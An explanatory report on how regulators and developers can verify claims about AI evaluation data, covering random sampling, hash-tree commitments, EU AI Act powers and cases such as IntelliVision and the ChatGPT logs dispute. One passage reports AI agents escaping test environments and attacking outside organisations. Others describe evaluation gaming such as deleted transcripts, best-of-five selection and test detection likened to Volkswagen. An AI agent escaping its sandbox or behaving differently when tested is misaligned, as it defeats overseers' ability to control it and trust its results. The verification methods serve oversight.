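# How developers and regulators can establish facts about AI evaluation data that only one of them can see in full

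## Who holds evaluation data, and why the other side cannot see all of it

AI developers measure what their models can do, and what they refuse to do, by scoring them on sets of test questions and tasks. Regulators, customers and outside assessors rely on these scores, often without having seen most of the data behind them. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of 10,000 dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. The regulator may read only a few hundred of the requests, and has to decide how far to believe the developer's report about the rest.

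The 99% comes from an evaluation dataset. Its items are the units of the test, here the 10,000 requests. An answer key gives the correct result for each item, which is nearly always "refuse" in this test but would differ from question to question in a chemistry exam. Scoring rules determine what counts as correct, such as whether a reply that apologizes and then gives half of the recipe is a refusal. The transcripts are full records of each attempt the model makes at each item. A change in any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. If the model failed on 150 requests, but the developer's rule counts 50 half-answers among them as refusals, the reported failure rate drops from 1.5% to 1%.

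The holder is the party that has the whole dataset, and the checker must rely on it without seeing all of it. In the example, the developer is the holder. The roles reverse when an outside assessor or a regulator writes its own test and reports a bad result, because the developer must then answer for failures on questions it may never have read.

A checker that cannot see all the data can examine a sample. The two parties can also make a binding written agreement to treat a particular statement as true for a stated purpose, which makes it an agreed fact (lawyers call it a stipulation). Often the checker has neither and relies on the holder's unverified assurance.

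### Why holders keep data closed

The most AI-specific reason to withhold evaluation data is contamination, the exposure of a model to test items or answers before the test. A contaminated model can score well by recall, which makes its score weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private set, because outsiders could reach the model only through OpenAI's interface and the puzzles would have passed through the company's systems. The risk of contamination is a strong reason to hide test items from developers and the public, but a weak reason to hide them from a regulator that can prevent leaks, since a regulator trains no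 competing model.

Hazardous content is a stronger reason to withhold data. The questions in a test of cyberattack or weapons knowledge may contain sensitive material, and the answers may contain more. In the refusal test, most of the 9,900 refusals would be safe to read. But the regulator most needs to see the hundred or so transcripts in which the model complied, and those might contain working instructions.

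Users' privacy can restrict access when the items describe real people. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency, gives the example of an assessor who may need loan applicants' personal data to find out whether a model discriminates in its loan recommendations. The same privacy problem would arise if a developer built its 10,000 requests from real conversations. Researchers can obscure names and details before they store the data, but a detail that identifies someone is sometimes also needed to judge whether the model answered correctly.

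The fourth reason is trade secrets. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, developers guard their training methods, the procedures their models use to produce answers, and the workings of their safeguards. A transcript that shows which filter stopped a request, and what wording triggered it, would help competitors and anyone who wants to get around the filter.

All four reasons are legitimate, but a holder with something embarrassing to hide can cite any of them, and an outside checker cannot tell which motive is the real one. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may keep training data closed as a defence against copyright claims, and that a developer has an incentive to swap one model version for another between the test and the release.

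The reasons for withholding evaluation data do not always justify withholding all of it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and all data relevant to the audit. They want outside assessors of AI models to have similarly deep access under technical, physical and legal safeguards. They also concede that remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft and manipulation, so developers have reason to fear leaks. In practice, the dispute is mostly about who may see the data, where, and how much of it.

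### When both sides have something to hide

Bucknall and colleagues define this situation as a mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem exists when one party needs information that the other knows and wants to keep private. It is mutual when this happens in both directions at once.

When an outside assessor tests a commercial model, each side usually wants to verify something about the other. The assessor wants to know exactly which model version it is testing, and often wants a version without safeguards and some information about the training data. The developer wants assurance that the assessor stays within agreed limits and handles secrets safely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch what the assessor does, which lets the developer see the test items. When the test runs through the developer's interface, the developer can in principle record every question. Some companies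 offer "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside assessors get this option or could verify it if they did.

They compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test from signs such as steering position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked. A developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

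There is also a case for assessors being open about their tests. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they cannot read, and developers know their own models best. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for the quality of secret tests, and that giving assessors more information about the model would bring much of the same benefit while preserving their independence. The first option requires trusting another body, which would itself have to see the test items. The second seems sounder, but it depends on developers sharing more of the information they now protect.

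### What EU law lets a regulator demand

Before August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, depended on companies' goodwill for access to the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led that far. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. ("Provider" is the Act's word for the company that puts the model on the market.)

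A regulator usually starts by requesting information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission may ask for the documentation the provider already has to draw up and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It must state the purpose and set a deadline, and the provider must supply what it asks for. This power appears broad enough to cover items, scoring rules and transcripts, but the article does not mention evaluation datasets or create a right to a whole one. A provider with 10,000 transcripts could argue that 300 are enough for the purpose and the rest are unnecessary. Secrecy alone would be a weaker objection, because Article 78 of the Act, which Cen and Alur quote in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, obliges the authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive.

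*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may extend to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. In EU evaluations, the Commission may also address the complaint about developers watching the test by making the provider switch off any logging of what the Commission does, to the extent that the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it.

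These are rights to the model, though, which let the Commission produce its own new dataset. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments for this. A new test can cast doubt on the developer's 99% figure but cannot show how the developer arrived at it. To see that, the Commission needs the old transcripts, which it would have to request or perhaps obtain through employee-level access.

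The Act gives outside assessors broader access to data for high-risk AI systems. One route to approval, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, has a notified body (an independent certifier) examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Point 4.3 of the annex, as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's compliance guide, grants that body "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", where relevant, including by remote means under security safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 10* quotes the definition of testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. It is unclear whether this includes transcripts. Still, a certifier of a high-risk system starts with a right to the full data sets, while the AI Office has to show that access is necessary, even for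 a far more capable general-purpose model. The high-risk rules will apply only from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, ignores a request, or refuses access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The risk of a fine makes a written assurance to the Commission more credible than the same statement in a press release. How much more depends on the chance that someone would discover a false assurance, which is small while nobody outside the company can see the data.

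The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents that summer in which their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal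 EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not before January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers run many of their most revealing tests before release, so a broad reading of the exemption could put some transcripts from those tests out of the regulator's reach.

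A provider that faces a fine has its own need to check evidence, this time evidence held by the Commission. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the procedural regulation entitles the provider to the documents mentioned in them, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers and outside technical experts may read the unredacted file, and in exceptional cases the Commission may withhold documents even from them. The Commission does not disclose its own internal documents.

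For now, most of the information comes from developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups. The groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

### Reading a part to learn about the whole

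A checker can verify a claim about evaluation data without reading all of it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models already asks developers for samples of inputs and outputs, and the statistics of sampling are much older than AI. The population is the full set that the claim is about, here the 10,000 transcripts, and the sample is the part that the checker examines. In a random sample, each transcript has a known chance of selection that neither party can influence, which lets the checker draw conclusions about the whole population. If the developer chose 300 transcripts itself, it could pick only good ones, so the checker could not use them to draw conclusions about the rest.

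The checker usually uses the sample to estimate a defect rate, the share of items that lack some stated property, such as a correct score. The estimate is a range with a confidence level. Suppose the regulator concludes, at 95% confidence, that between 0.5% and 2% of the transcripts have a wrong score. The 95% means that if the regulator repeatedly drew fresh samples and worked out a range from each, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true share. The regulator cannot tell from the range whether any particular transcript it has not read is scored correctly.

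Someone also has to decide what happens when the range is too wide to show whether the developer complied. Cen and Alur connect this to the burden of proof. If the law presumes compliance, an inconclusive sample is enough for the developer to be treated as compliant, whereas under a presumption of noncompliance the developer would have more to prove. A holder that controls how much the checker may read therefore has a strong reason to prefer a presumption of compliance.

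## Kinds of fact about a dataset, and which of them inspecting items can settle

A developer that claims its model refused 99% of 10,000 dangerous requests also implies that it scored the replies correctly, that the requests were all different, that they covered the dangers that matter, that none were in the model's training data, and that it reported every run. A regulator could check some of these claims by reading transcripts, but others would remain unsettled even if it read all 10,000.

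### Six kinds of fact

Most claims about an evaluation dataset concern one of the following:

- A property of one item, such as whether the answer key to a chemistry question is right, or whether a particular transcript shows a refusal.
- A rate over all items, such as the share of the 10,000 scores that are wrong.
- A count of distinct items. A set of 10,000 requests may contain only 2,000 different ones, each in five wordings.
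- Coverage of a subject, such as whether the requests deal with all the main classes of chemical weapon or only with nerve agents.
- History, meaning what happened to the items before the checker saw them: who had read them, whether the developer trained a model on them, and how someone chose them.
- Completeness, meaning that no other items or runs exist beyond those the holder has declared.

These facts can vary independently. Every score in a dataset can be correct while a fifth of the items repeat one another, and 10,000 distinct requests can all be about nerve agents. Unlike history, which concerns the items the checker has, completeness concerns items it may not know exist. A single transcript can also raise more than one kind of question. Whether the reply is a refusal is a property of that item, but whether the model wrote the reply is part of its history, because the developer could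 have edited the file.

### The same-view argument

To find out whether inspection can settle a fact, a checker can ask one question: could two datasets that differ in this fact show me the same thing? If they could, inspection will not settle it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on what it sees.
2. Two possible states of the world give the checker the same view.
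3. The claim is true in only one of them.
4. Therefore, no procedure confined to that view can settle the claim.

Suppose an honest developer runs 1,000 dangerous requests and its model complies with 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. Another developer runs 1,050 requests and its model complies with 70, a failure rate of 6.7%. The second developer then deletes the 50 worst transcripts and renumbers the rest. Each developer hands over 1,000 transcripts with 20 failures and says these are all the runs it made. If the two sets of files look the same, the regulator has to reach the same verdict on both developers, however carefully it reads the transcripts and however good its chemists are, and it will be wrong about one of them.

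The premise that the verdict depends only on what the checker sees is nearly true by definition, if "sees" includes the checker's background knowledge. People are more likely to dispute whether both states are possible. A developer might say that it could not have deleted 50 transcripts without a dozen engineers noticing. That may be a good reason to believe the developer, but the regulator would be relying on its knowledge of the company, not on the transcripts. If the regulator put the chance of deletion at 10% before reading the transcripts, and they were equally probable either way, it should still put the chance at 10% afterwards.

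Computer scientists use the same reasoning to prove that a machine with access to only part of a network cannot perform certain tasks. They usually respond by making the task easier or giving the machine more information, and either approach could work here. The developer could claim only that 2% of the 1,000 transcripts it supplied show a failure, which the regulator can check by reading them. Or it could give the regulator something besides the transcripts. Much then depends on who decides what the regulator may see. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, links the assurance an assessment can give to its independence, including whether the developer controls which systems the assessor examines and what questions it may ask.

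### Why random samples work for rates

Taken literally, the same-view argument implies that a sample can never establish a rate, which may seem too strong a conclusion. For example, a regulator that reads 300 of 10,000 transcripts might find 300 correct scores whether the whole set contains no wrong scores or 500.

Random sampling largely answers this objection. If 500 of the 10,000 scores are wrong, a random sample of 300 will miss all of them less than one time in a million. If the regulator finds no wrong scores in the sample, it can therefore conclude, with a tiny risk of being mistaken, that fewer than 5% of the scores are wrong. It cannot conclude that every score is right, because a sample of 300 would miss a single wrong score 97% of the time.

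The argument also has a version for random samples. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test with two rates: how often it correctly flags a developer that breaks the rules, and how often it wrongly flags one that follows them. Suppose that every possible view is equally likely whether the developer's claim is true or false. Then, for any rule the checker uses to decide when to reject the claim,

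P(reject | claim true) = P(reject | claim false).

A regulator that wants to accuse no more than 5% of honest developers will then catch no more than 5% of dishonest ones. The regulator is in this position with the 50 deleted transcripts, because even a random sample of the 1,000 that remain cannot include them.

Counts of distinct items are harder to check by sampling than rates. Suppose a 1,000-item set contains 800 different questions and 200 reworded duplicates, each based on a different original. A checker that compares all 1,000 items can find the duplicates, once the parties have agreed how much two questions must differ to count as distinct. A checker that reads 50 items at random will see no duplicates about 61% of the time, because its sample won't include both versions of any question.

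The checker finds many more twins if it is allowed to search the whole set for a match to each sampled item. Since 400 of the 1,000 items belong to a pair, it should find twins for about 20 of its 50. But then someone, or some software that both sides trust, needs access to all the items.

How the duplicates are spread also affects how easily a sample reveals them. If all 200 were rewordings of one question, a sample of 50 would contain about ten versions of it, and the checker would notice at once, but the set would still have 800 distinct questions. A checker therefore cannot infer the number of distinct questions from the repeats in its sample unless it knows something about how the duplicates are spread. The number of distinct questions matters because a model that answers a question correctly will probably answer a rewording correctly too, so 1,000 results with many duplicates are weaker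 evidence than 1,000 results on different questions.

Coverage is similarly hard to establish from a sample. If the sample contains a request about toxins, that proves the set includes the topic, but finding none proves little. If 20 of the 10,000 requests are about toxins, a random sample of 300 will miss them all about 54% of the time. The checker also needs a list of topics that the test ought to cover, which reading the items won't provide. Two chemists could read the full set and still disagree about its coverage because they disagree about what belongs to the subject.

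| Kind of fact | Can a random sample settle it? | Can reading every item settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property of one item | Only for items in the sample | Yes, if the item contains what the checker needs to judge it |
| Rate over all items | Yes, within a range and with a known risk of error | Yes, if the checker can judge each item |
| Count of distinct items | Rarely, unless the checker can search the whole set for twins | Yes, under an agreed definition of a duplicate |
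| Coverage of a subject | It can show that a topic is present, but rarely that it is absent | Yes, against an agreed list of topics |
| History | No | No |
| Completeness | No | No |

Inspecting an item can settle a property of that item only if the item contains the information needed to check it. A competent reader can tell whether the answer to an arithmetic question is right from the question and answer alone. But checking the label "aged 34" on a photograph requires a birth certificate or some other record of the person, because the same photograph could show someone aged 37.

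### What outside records can add

An item's history is hard to establish by inspection because training a model on a question does not change the question. Suppose a model scores 95% on a set of 1,000 mathematics problems. The developer may have trained it on those problems, or it may be very good at mathematics. The problems are word for word the same in both cases, and the model's answers may be too. The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was partly about who had seen the items. It can be just as hard to see how the holder chose the items. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) found that someone can publish a misleadingly selected dataset as evidence of fairness and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

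Evidence outside the dataset can often distinguish the two states. A training log may list a file that contains the test questions. A cloud company's bills may show computing time for 1,050 runs when the developer has declared 1,000, and an employee may remember the missing runs. A commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data given in advance, can expose later changes.

The checker can also produce new evidence by testing the model on newly written problems. If the model scored 95% on the original problems but 70% on the new ones, that would suggest contamination, although the new problems might just be harder. Cen and Alur note that, more generally, the results of testing a finished model do not account for the developer's intentions or process.

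None of this refutes the same-view argument, whose conclusion covers only procedures confined to the original view. But the checker should ask the same question about each new record. For example, a training log might look the same after the developer removed a line from it, if the developer keeps the log on its own servers. A bill from an independent cloud company is stronger evidence because the developer cannot easily rewrite it.

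Outside records are also better at disproving claims about history and completeness than at proving them. One record of an undeclared run would refute the claim that there were only 1,000 runs. To prove the claim, the checker would have to rule out other runs on any machine, including machines it does not know about. The checker can make an undeclared run less plausible, but it will usually have to rely on the developer's assurance for whatever it cannot rule out.

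### What penalties can add

Another objection is that a holder facing a heavy penalty will tell the truth, so what the checker can see matters less. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and a company can pay up to $51,744 each time it violates a final FTC consent order. Such a penalty may well change what companies do. If it reduces the share of developers that delete bad transcripts from 10% to 2%, for example, a regulator has better reason to trust the next developer it deals with.

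Even with the penalty, the regulator cannot tell an honest set of transcripts from a doctored one by inspecting them. As with the EU's fines, the deterrent effect depends on the chance of discovery. If that chance is 1%, the expected cost of the maximum FTC penalty for one violation is about $517. Penalties are therefore most useful for facts that a former employee or a leaked log might eventually expose, and least useful for facts that leave no trace outside the holder's own files.

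### IntelliVision and the number of faces

IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, promised on its website "zero gender or racial bias" through training on "millions of faces". In a complaint announced in December 2024, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 different people and then generated multiple variants of those images. The dispute concerned training data, but variants can inflate a count of test items in the same way.

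The FTC's allegation that IntelliVision falsely advertised training on millions of faces depends on what counts as a face. With 20 variants of each person, 100,000 people would yield two million pictures. The advertisement would be true if every picture counts as a face, but it overstated the number at least twentyfold if each person has one face. IntelliVision had also advertised training on "millions of images", which the variants might have made accurate. The FTC quoted that phrase in its complaint, but it charged the claim about faces as false, not the one about images.

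A checker that opened the pictures one at a time would have seen a face in each, but would have had to compare the pictures with one another to count the people. That comparison is harder if software has changed the angle or lighting. The FTC did not explain in its complaint how it arrived at 100,000.

The FTC could more easily check IntelliVision's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, without relying on the company's own data. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes its test results. As of 19 December 2023, the algorithms were not among the 100 best for false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST's results also showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

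Whether unequal error rates amount to "bias" also depends on how the word is defined. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case but declined to settle the definition. He wrote that equal error rates are one possible standard, and that others might be based on the developers' intentions or how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he thought the company had to be able to substantiate every reasonable reading.

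That rule seems sensible for evaluation data too. A developer that advertises a test of "10,000 items" could easily say whether rewordings count. If it does not say, it should be able to support the claim with each item and its rewordings counted as one.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on what counts as a face. The FTC received no public comments on the settlement and approved the final order 5–0. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the announcement to 14 January 2025.

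The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them. The company must document the number of images in each test and, separately, the number of different people in them. It must also record how it modified the images and keep any information that contradicts the results. These requirements should prevent the same confusion about test images. But the duty does not cover training images, and the list of banned misrepresentations does not mention the size of the training data.

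The order also lets the FTC see more than the advertising showed. IntelliVision must produce records within ten days of a written request and swear to its reports under penalty of perjury, and FTC staff may interview anyone affiliated with the company who agrees. But the company still keeps its own test records. If it ran an unfavourable test and left it out, the FTC would see the same files as if it had never run the test. An interview might reveal the omission, if the person interviewed remembers the test and is willing to talk about it.

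### Pieces and the error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces claimed that the software's rate of "critical" hallucinations, or made-up statements, was below 0.001% and that its rate of "severe" ones was below one in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* describes the company's 2024 settlement with the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, over how it had advertised the software's accuracy.

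Healthcare Dive reported that Paxton called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate. It had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written commitment to the state, and stressed that this was not a financial settlement. The agreement therefore does not establish the true error rate.

The two advertised limits are equal, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. Neither means much without a definition of "critical" or "severe". One doctor might call a wrong dose severe only if it could injure the patient, while another might count every wrong dose. They could read the same summaries, agree about every mistake and still report different rates.

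The unit matters as well. Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, a limit of one in 100,000 allows fewer than 54 bad summaries in 5.4 million. If the rate is per statement and each summary contains, say, 20 statements, the same limit allows almost 1,080 errors, or up to one bad summary in every 5,000. A hospital would want to know which unit the company means.

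Even with both definitions fixed, the hospital would need the patients' charts as well as the summaries to check the rate, because "Allergic to penicillin" reads the same whether the software took it from the chart or invented it.

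## The list of items, and who draws the sample

A checker can draw a random sample only from items it knows about, so it needs an item list, meaning a complete register of the items in the dataset. Its conclusions apply only to the items on that list. A sample therefore cannot reveal transcripts that a developer deleted before writing the list.

In election audits and accounting too, whoever writes the list can influence the result as much as whoever draws the sample. An election auditor who pulls paper ballots at random first needs to know how many ballots each box contains. An accountant who picks invoices from a list the company printed will never pick one the company left off.

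### The procedure, in order

The parties can limit that influence by taking six steps in a fixed order:

1. Define the item, so that both sides agree on what counts as one unit of the dataset.
2. List every item, with a number and enough detail to find it again.
3. Fix the list, so that the holder cannot change it after learning which items the checker will read.
4. Draw the sample by a method that neither side controls.
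5. Open the drawn items, along with whatever else the checker needs to judge them.
6. Account for every drawn item that the holder refuses to open.

The definition of an item matters most when a model attempts each request several times. Five attempts at each of 10,000 requests produce 50,000 transcripts, and a developer that lists only one attempt per request can pick the best of the five. If the model complies with a request half the time, the developer has about a 97% chance of having at least one refusal to show. The developer can't choose this way if the parties define each attempt as an item.

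The holder will sometimes have a good reason to refuse to open an item, such as dangerous content or a user's privacy. Say the regulator draws 300 transcripts, the developer opens 288, and all 288 have correct scores. If the regulator ignores the other 12, it will report no wrong scores, but if all 12 have wrong scores, the share in the sample is 4%. The regulator should report both figures, or have someone with clearance read the 12. Drawing 12 replacements would not solve the problem, because a developer that refused to open exactly the transcripts with wrong scores would end up with a sample that had none, however many the dataset contained.

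### Fixing the list with a hash tree

The holder can fix the list by giving the checker a commitment, which relies on a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that have the same hash. If the developer sends the regulator a hash of its dataset on Monday and the dataset itself on Friday, the regulator can hash the dataset it received and compare the two hashes to see whether anything changed.

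A single hash of the whole dataset is of little use to a checker that will see only a sample, because it would need every item to recompute the hash. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem. With eight items, the developer builds one as follows:

1. It hashes each item, which gives H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
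3. It does the same with those four, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. It joins the last two and hashes them. The result is the root, which it sends to the regulator together with the number of items.

If the regulator then draws item 3, the developer hands over the item and the three hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The regulator hashes item 3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this root matches the one it received at the start, the regulator has confirmed, without seeing the other seven items, that item 3 is the same item the developer committed to, in the same position.

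Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to each item's proof. Each proof would need 14 hashes for the 10,000 transcripts and 20 for a million items, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

The proof can leak information about items that the checker did not draw. To prove item 3, the developer had to reveal H4, the hash of item 4. If item 4 is either "request 4: refused" or "request 4: complied", the regulator can hash both versions and see which one gives H4. This works for any item that the checker can guess, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string, called a salt, to each item before hashing it, and reveals the salt only when it opens the item. With a salt of 128 random bits, the regulator would have to try up to 2^128 salts for each guess, which no computer can do. Every item needs its own salt, because opening the first item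 would reveal a shared one.

Once the list is fixed, a computer program can draw the sample using a seed, a starting number that determines which positions it picks. Both sides can run the program with the same seed and confirm that they get the same 300 positions. The seed must be chosen after the developer commits to the list, because a developer that knew it earlier could run the program and put harmless transcripts in those positions.

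The developer should not choose the seed even then. If 500 of the 10,000 scores are wrong, about one seed in six million gives a sample of 300 with no wrong scores, and an ordinary computer could find one within minutes. Calculating the seed from the root would not help, since the developer could change one salt, get a new root and try again. The regulator should not choose the seed either, because the list may show each transcript's topic or length, and the regulator could use this to steer the sample towards transcripts that look suspicious.

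The parties could instead agree in advance to use the numbers from a public lottery held after the commitment. Alternatively, each side could commit to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and add them. But the side that reveals second learns the result first, and may refuse to go on if it dislikes the sample. The parties should agree beforehand on what happens in that case, for example by counting a developer that backs out as having failed the check.

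A commitment shows that the data hasn't changed since a certain date, but not what the holder left out before then. A developer that ran 1,050 requests and deleted the 50 worst transcripts before committing can still build a valid tree over the remaining 1,000, and every proof will pass.

An earlier commitment would make this harder. If the developer had committed to all 1,050 requests before running the model, the regulator would notice that 50 of them had no transcript. The developer could still avoid detection by running the test privately first and committing only to the requests that went well, but this carries some risk because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

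### Sampling what the holder did not hand over

Sometimes the holder searches its own data and hands over only what it considers relevant. This is routine in lawsuits, where a company may search a million files for the few thousand that the other side has asked for. The other side can read everything it receives without learning what the search missed.

The remainder test (lawyers also call it an elusion test) uses a random sample of the files that the company kept back to estimate how many relevant files its search missed. Suppose the company hands over 4,000 relevant files and keeps 1,000,000. A reviewer reads a random 3,000 of the kept files and finds three relevant ones, or 0.1%. This suggests that the search missed about 1,000 relevant files, so it found 4,000 out of roughly 5,000, or 80%.

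Three hits are a weak basis for an estimate, because chance could easily have produced one or six. At 95% confidence, the number of missed files is from about 200 to 2,900, so the search found between 58% and 95% of the relevant files. If the reviewer read 30,000 files and found 30 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to 74–86%. Even a reviewer who found nothing in 3,000 files could not rule out that the search had missed several hundred relevant files.

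The same test would work on a developer that used software to sort its transcripts and gave the regulator only those marked as compliance with a dangerous request. The regulator would sample the transcripts marked as refusals. Whoever reads the sample should also get some transcripts marked as compliance, without knowing which are which, because a reader who expects to find no compliance is more likely to overlook it. If the sample contained only three transcripts mislabeled as refusals, overlooking one would cut the estimated total of such transcripts by a third.

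### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had infringed its copyright by training the models behind ChatGPT on Times articles, and other publishers followed. The publishers also want to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users, and the evidence is in tens of billions of logged conversations that only OpenAI holds. The logs record ordinary use rather than a test, but the publishers are in much the same position as a regulator that wants to check a developer's claim about its transcripts.

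OpenAI (2025) gave its account of the negotiations in a court filing that November. The publishers had asked in May 2024 for the conversations related to their content. OpenAI replied that it compresses its logs for storage and could not readily search them, so the parties would need a sample. A year later the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more.

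OpenAI wrote a list of metadata about the conversations, and in August 2025 the publishers picked nearly 20 million conversations from it. Only a few details of a compressed conversation remain visible, such as its date, so the publishers had little chance to pick conversations based on their content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* cites a blog post in which OpenAI described the data as a random sampling of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

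OpenAI then began to decompress the chosen conversations and remove identifying details. But in October it proposed to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations the search found. The publishers went to court the next day to demand all 20 million. They accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement, while OpenAI said the parties had never discussed which of the sampled conversations it would hand over.

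On relevance, OpenAI argued that the publishers had asked only for conversations related to their content. By the publishers' own estimate, these were 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, or 0.001% to 0.006%. The rest would be the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case.

OpenAI argued that removing names does not make people anonymous. After AOL published the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the order was not limited to relevant ones. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, another court had ordered Anthropic to produce a whole sample of 5 million records, but OpenAI objected that full conversations reveal more than single questions and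 answers.

The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence. They also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI pointed out that the publishers had already negotiated search terms for other material in the same case, which makes this objection look weak.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She refused to reconsider in December, and OpenAI (2025) asked District Judge Sidney Stein to set aside all the orders. He upheld them on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), both judges thought that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. They considered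 users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing court order restricted how the parties could use the material.

Stein distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, while the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal. He also found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method. His review was limited, though. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a standard they could meet without being the best available.

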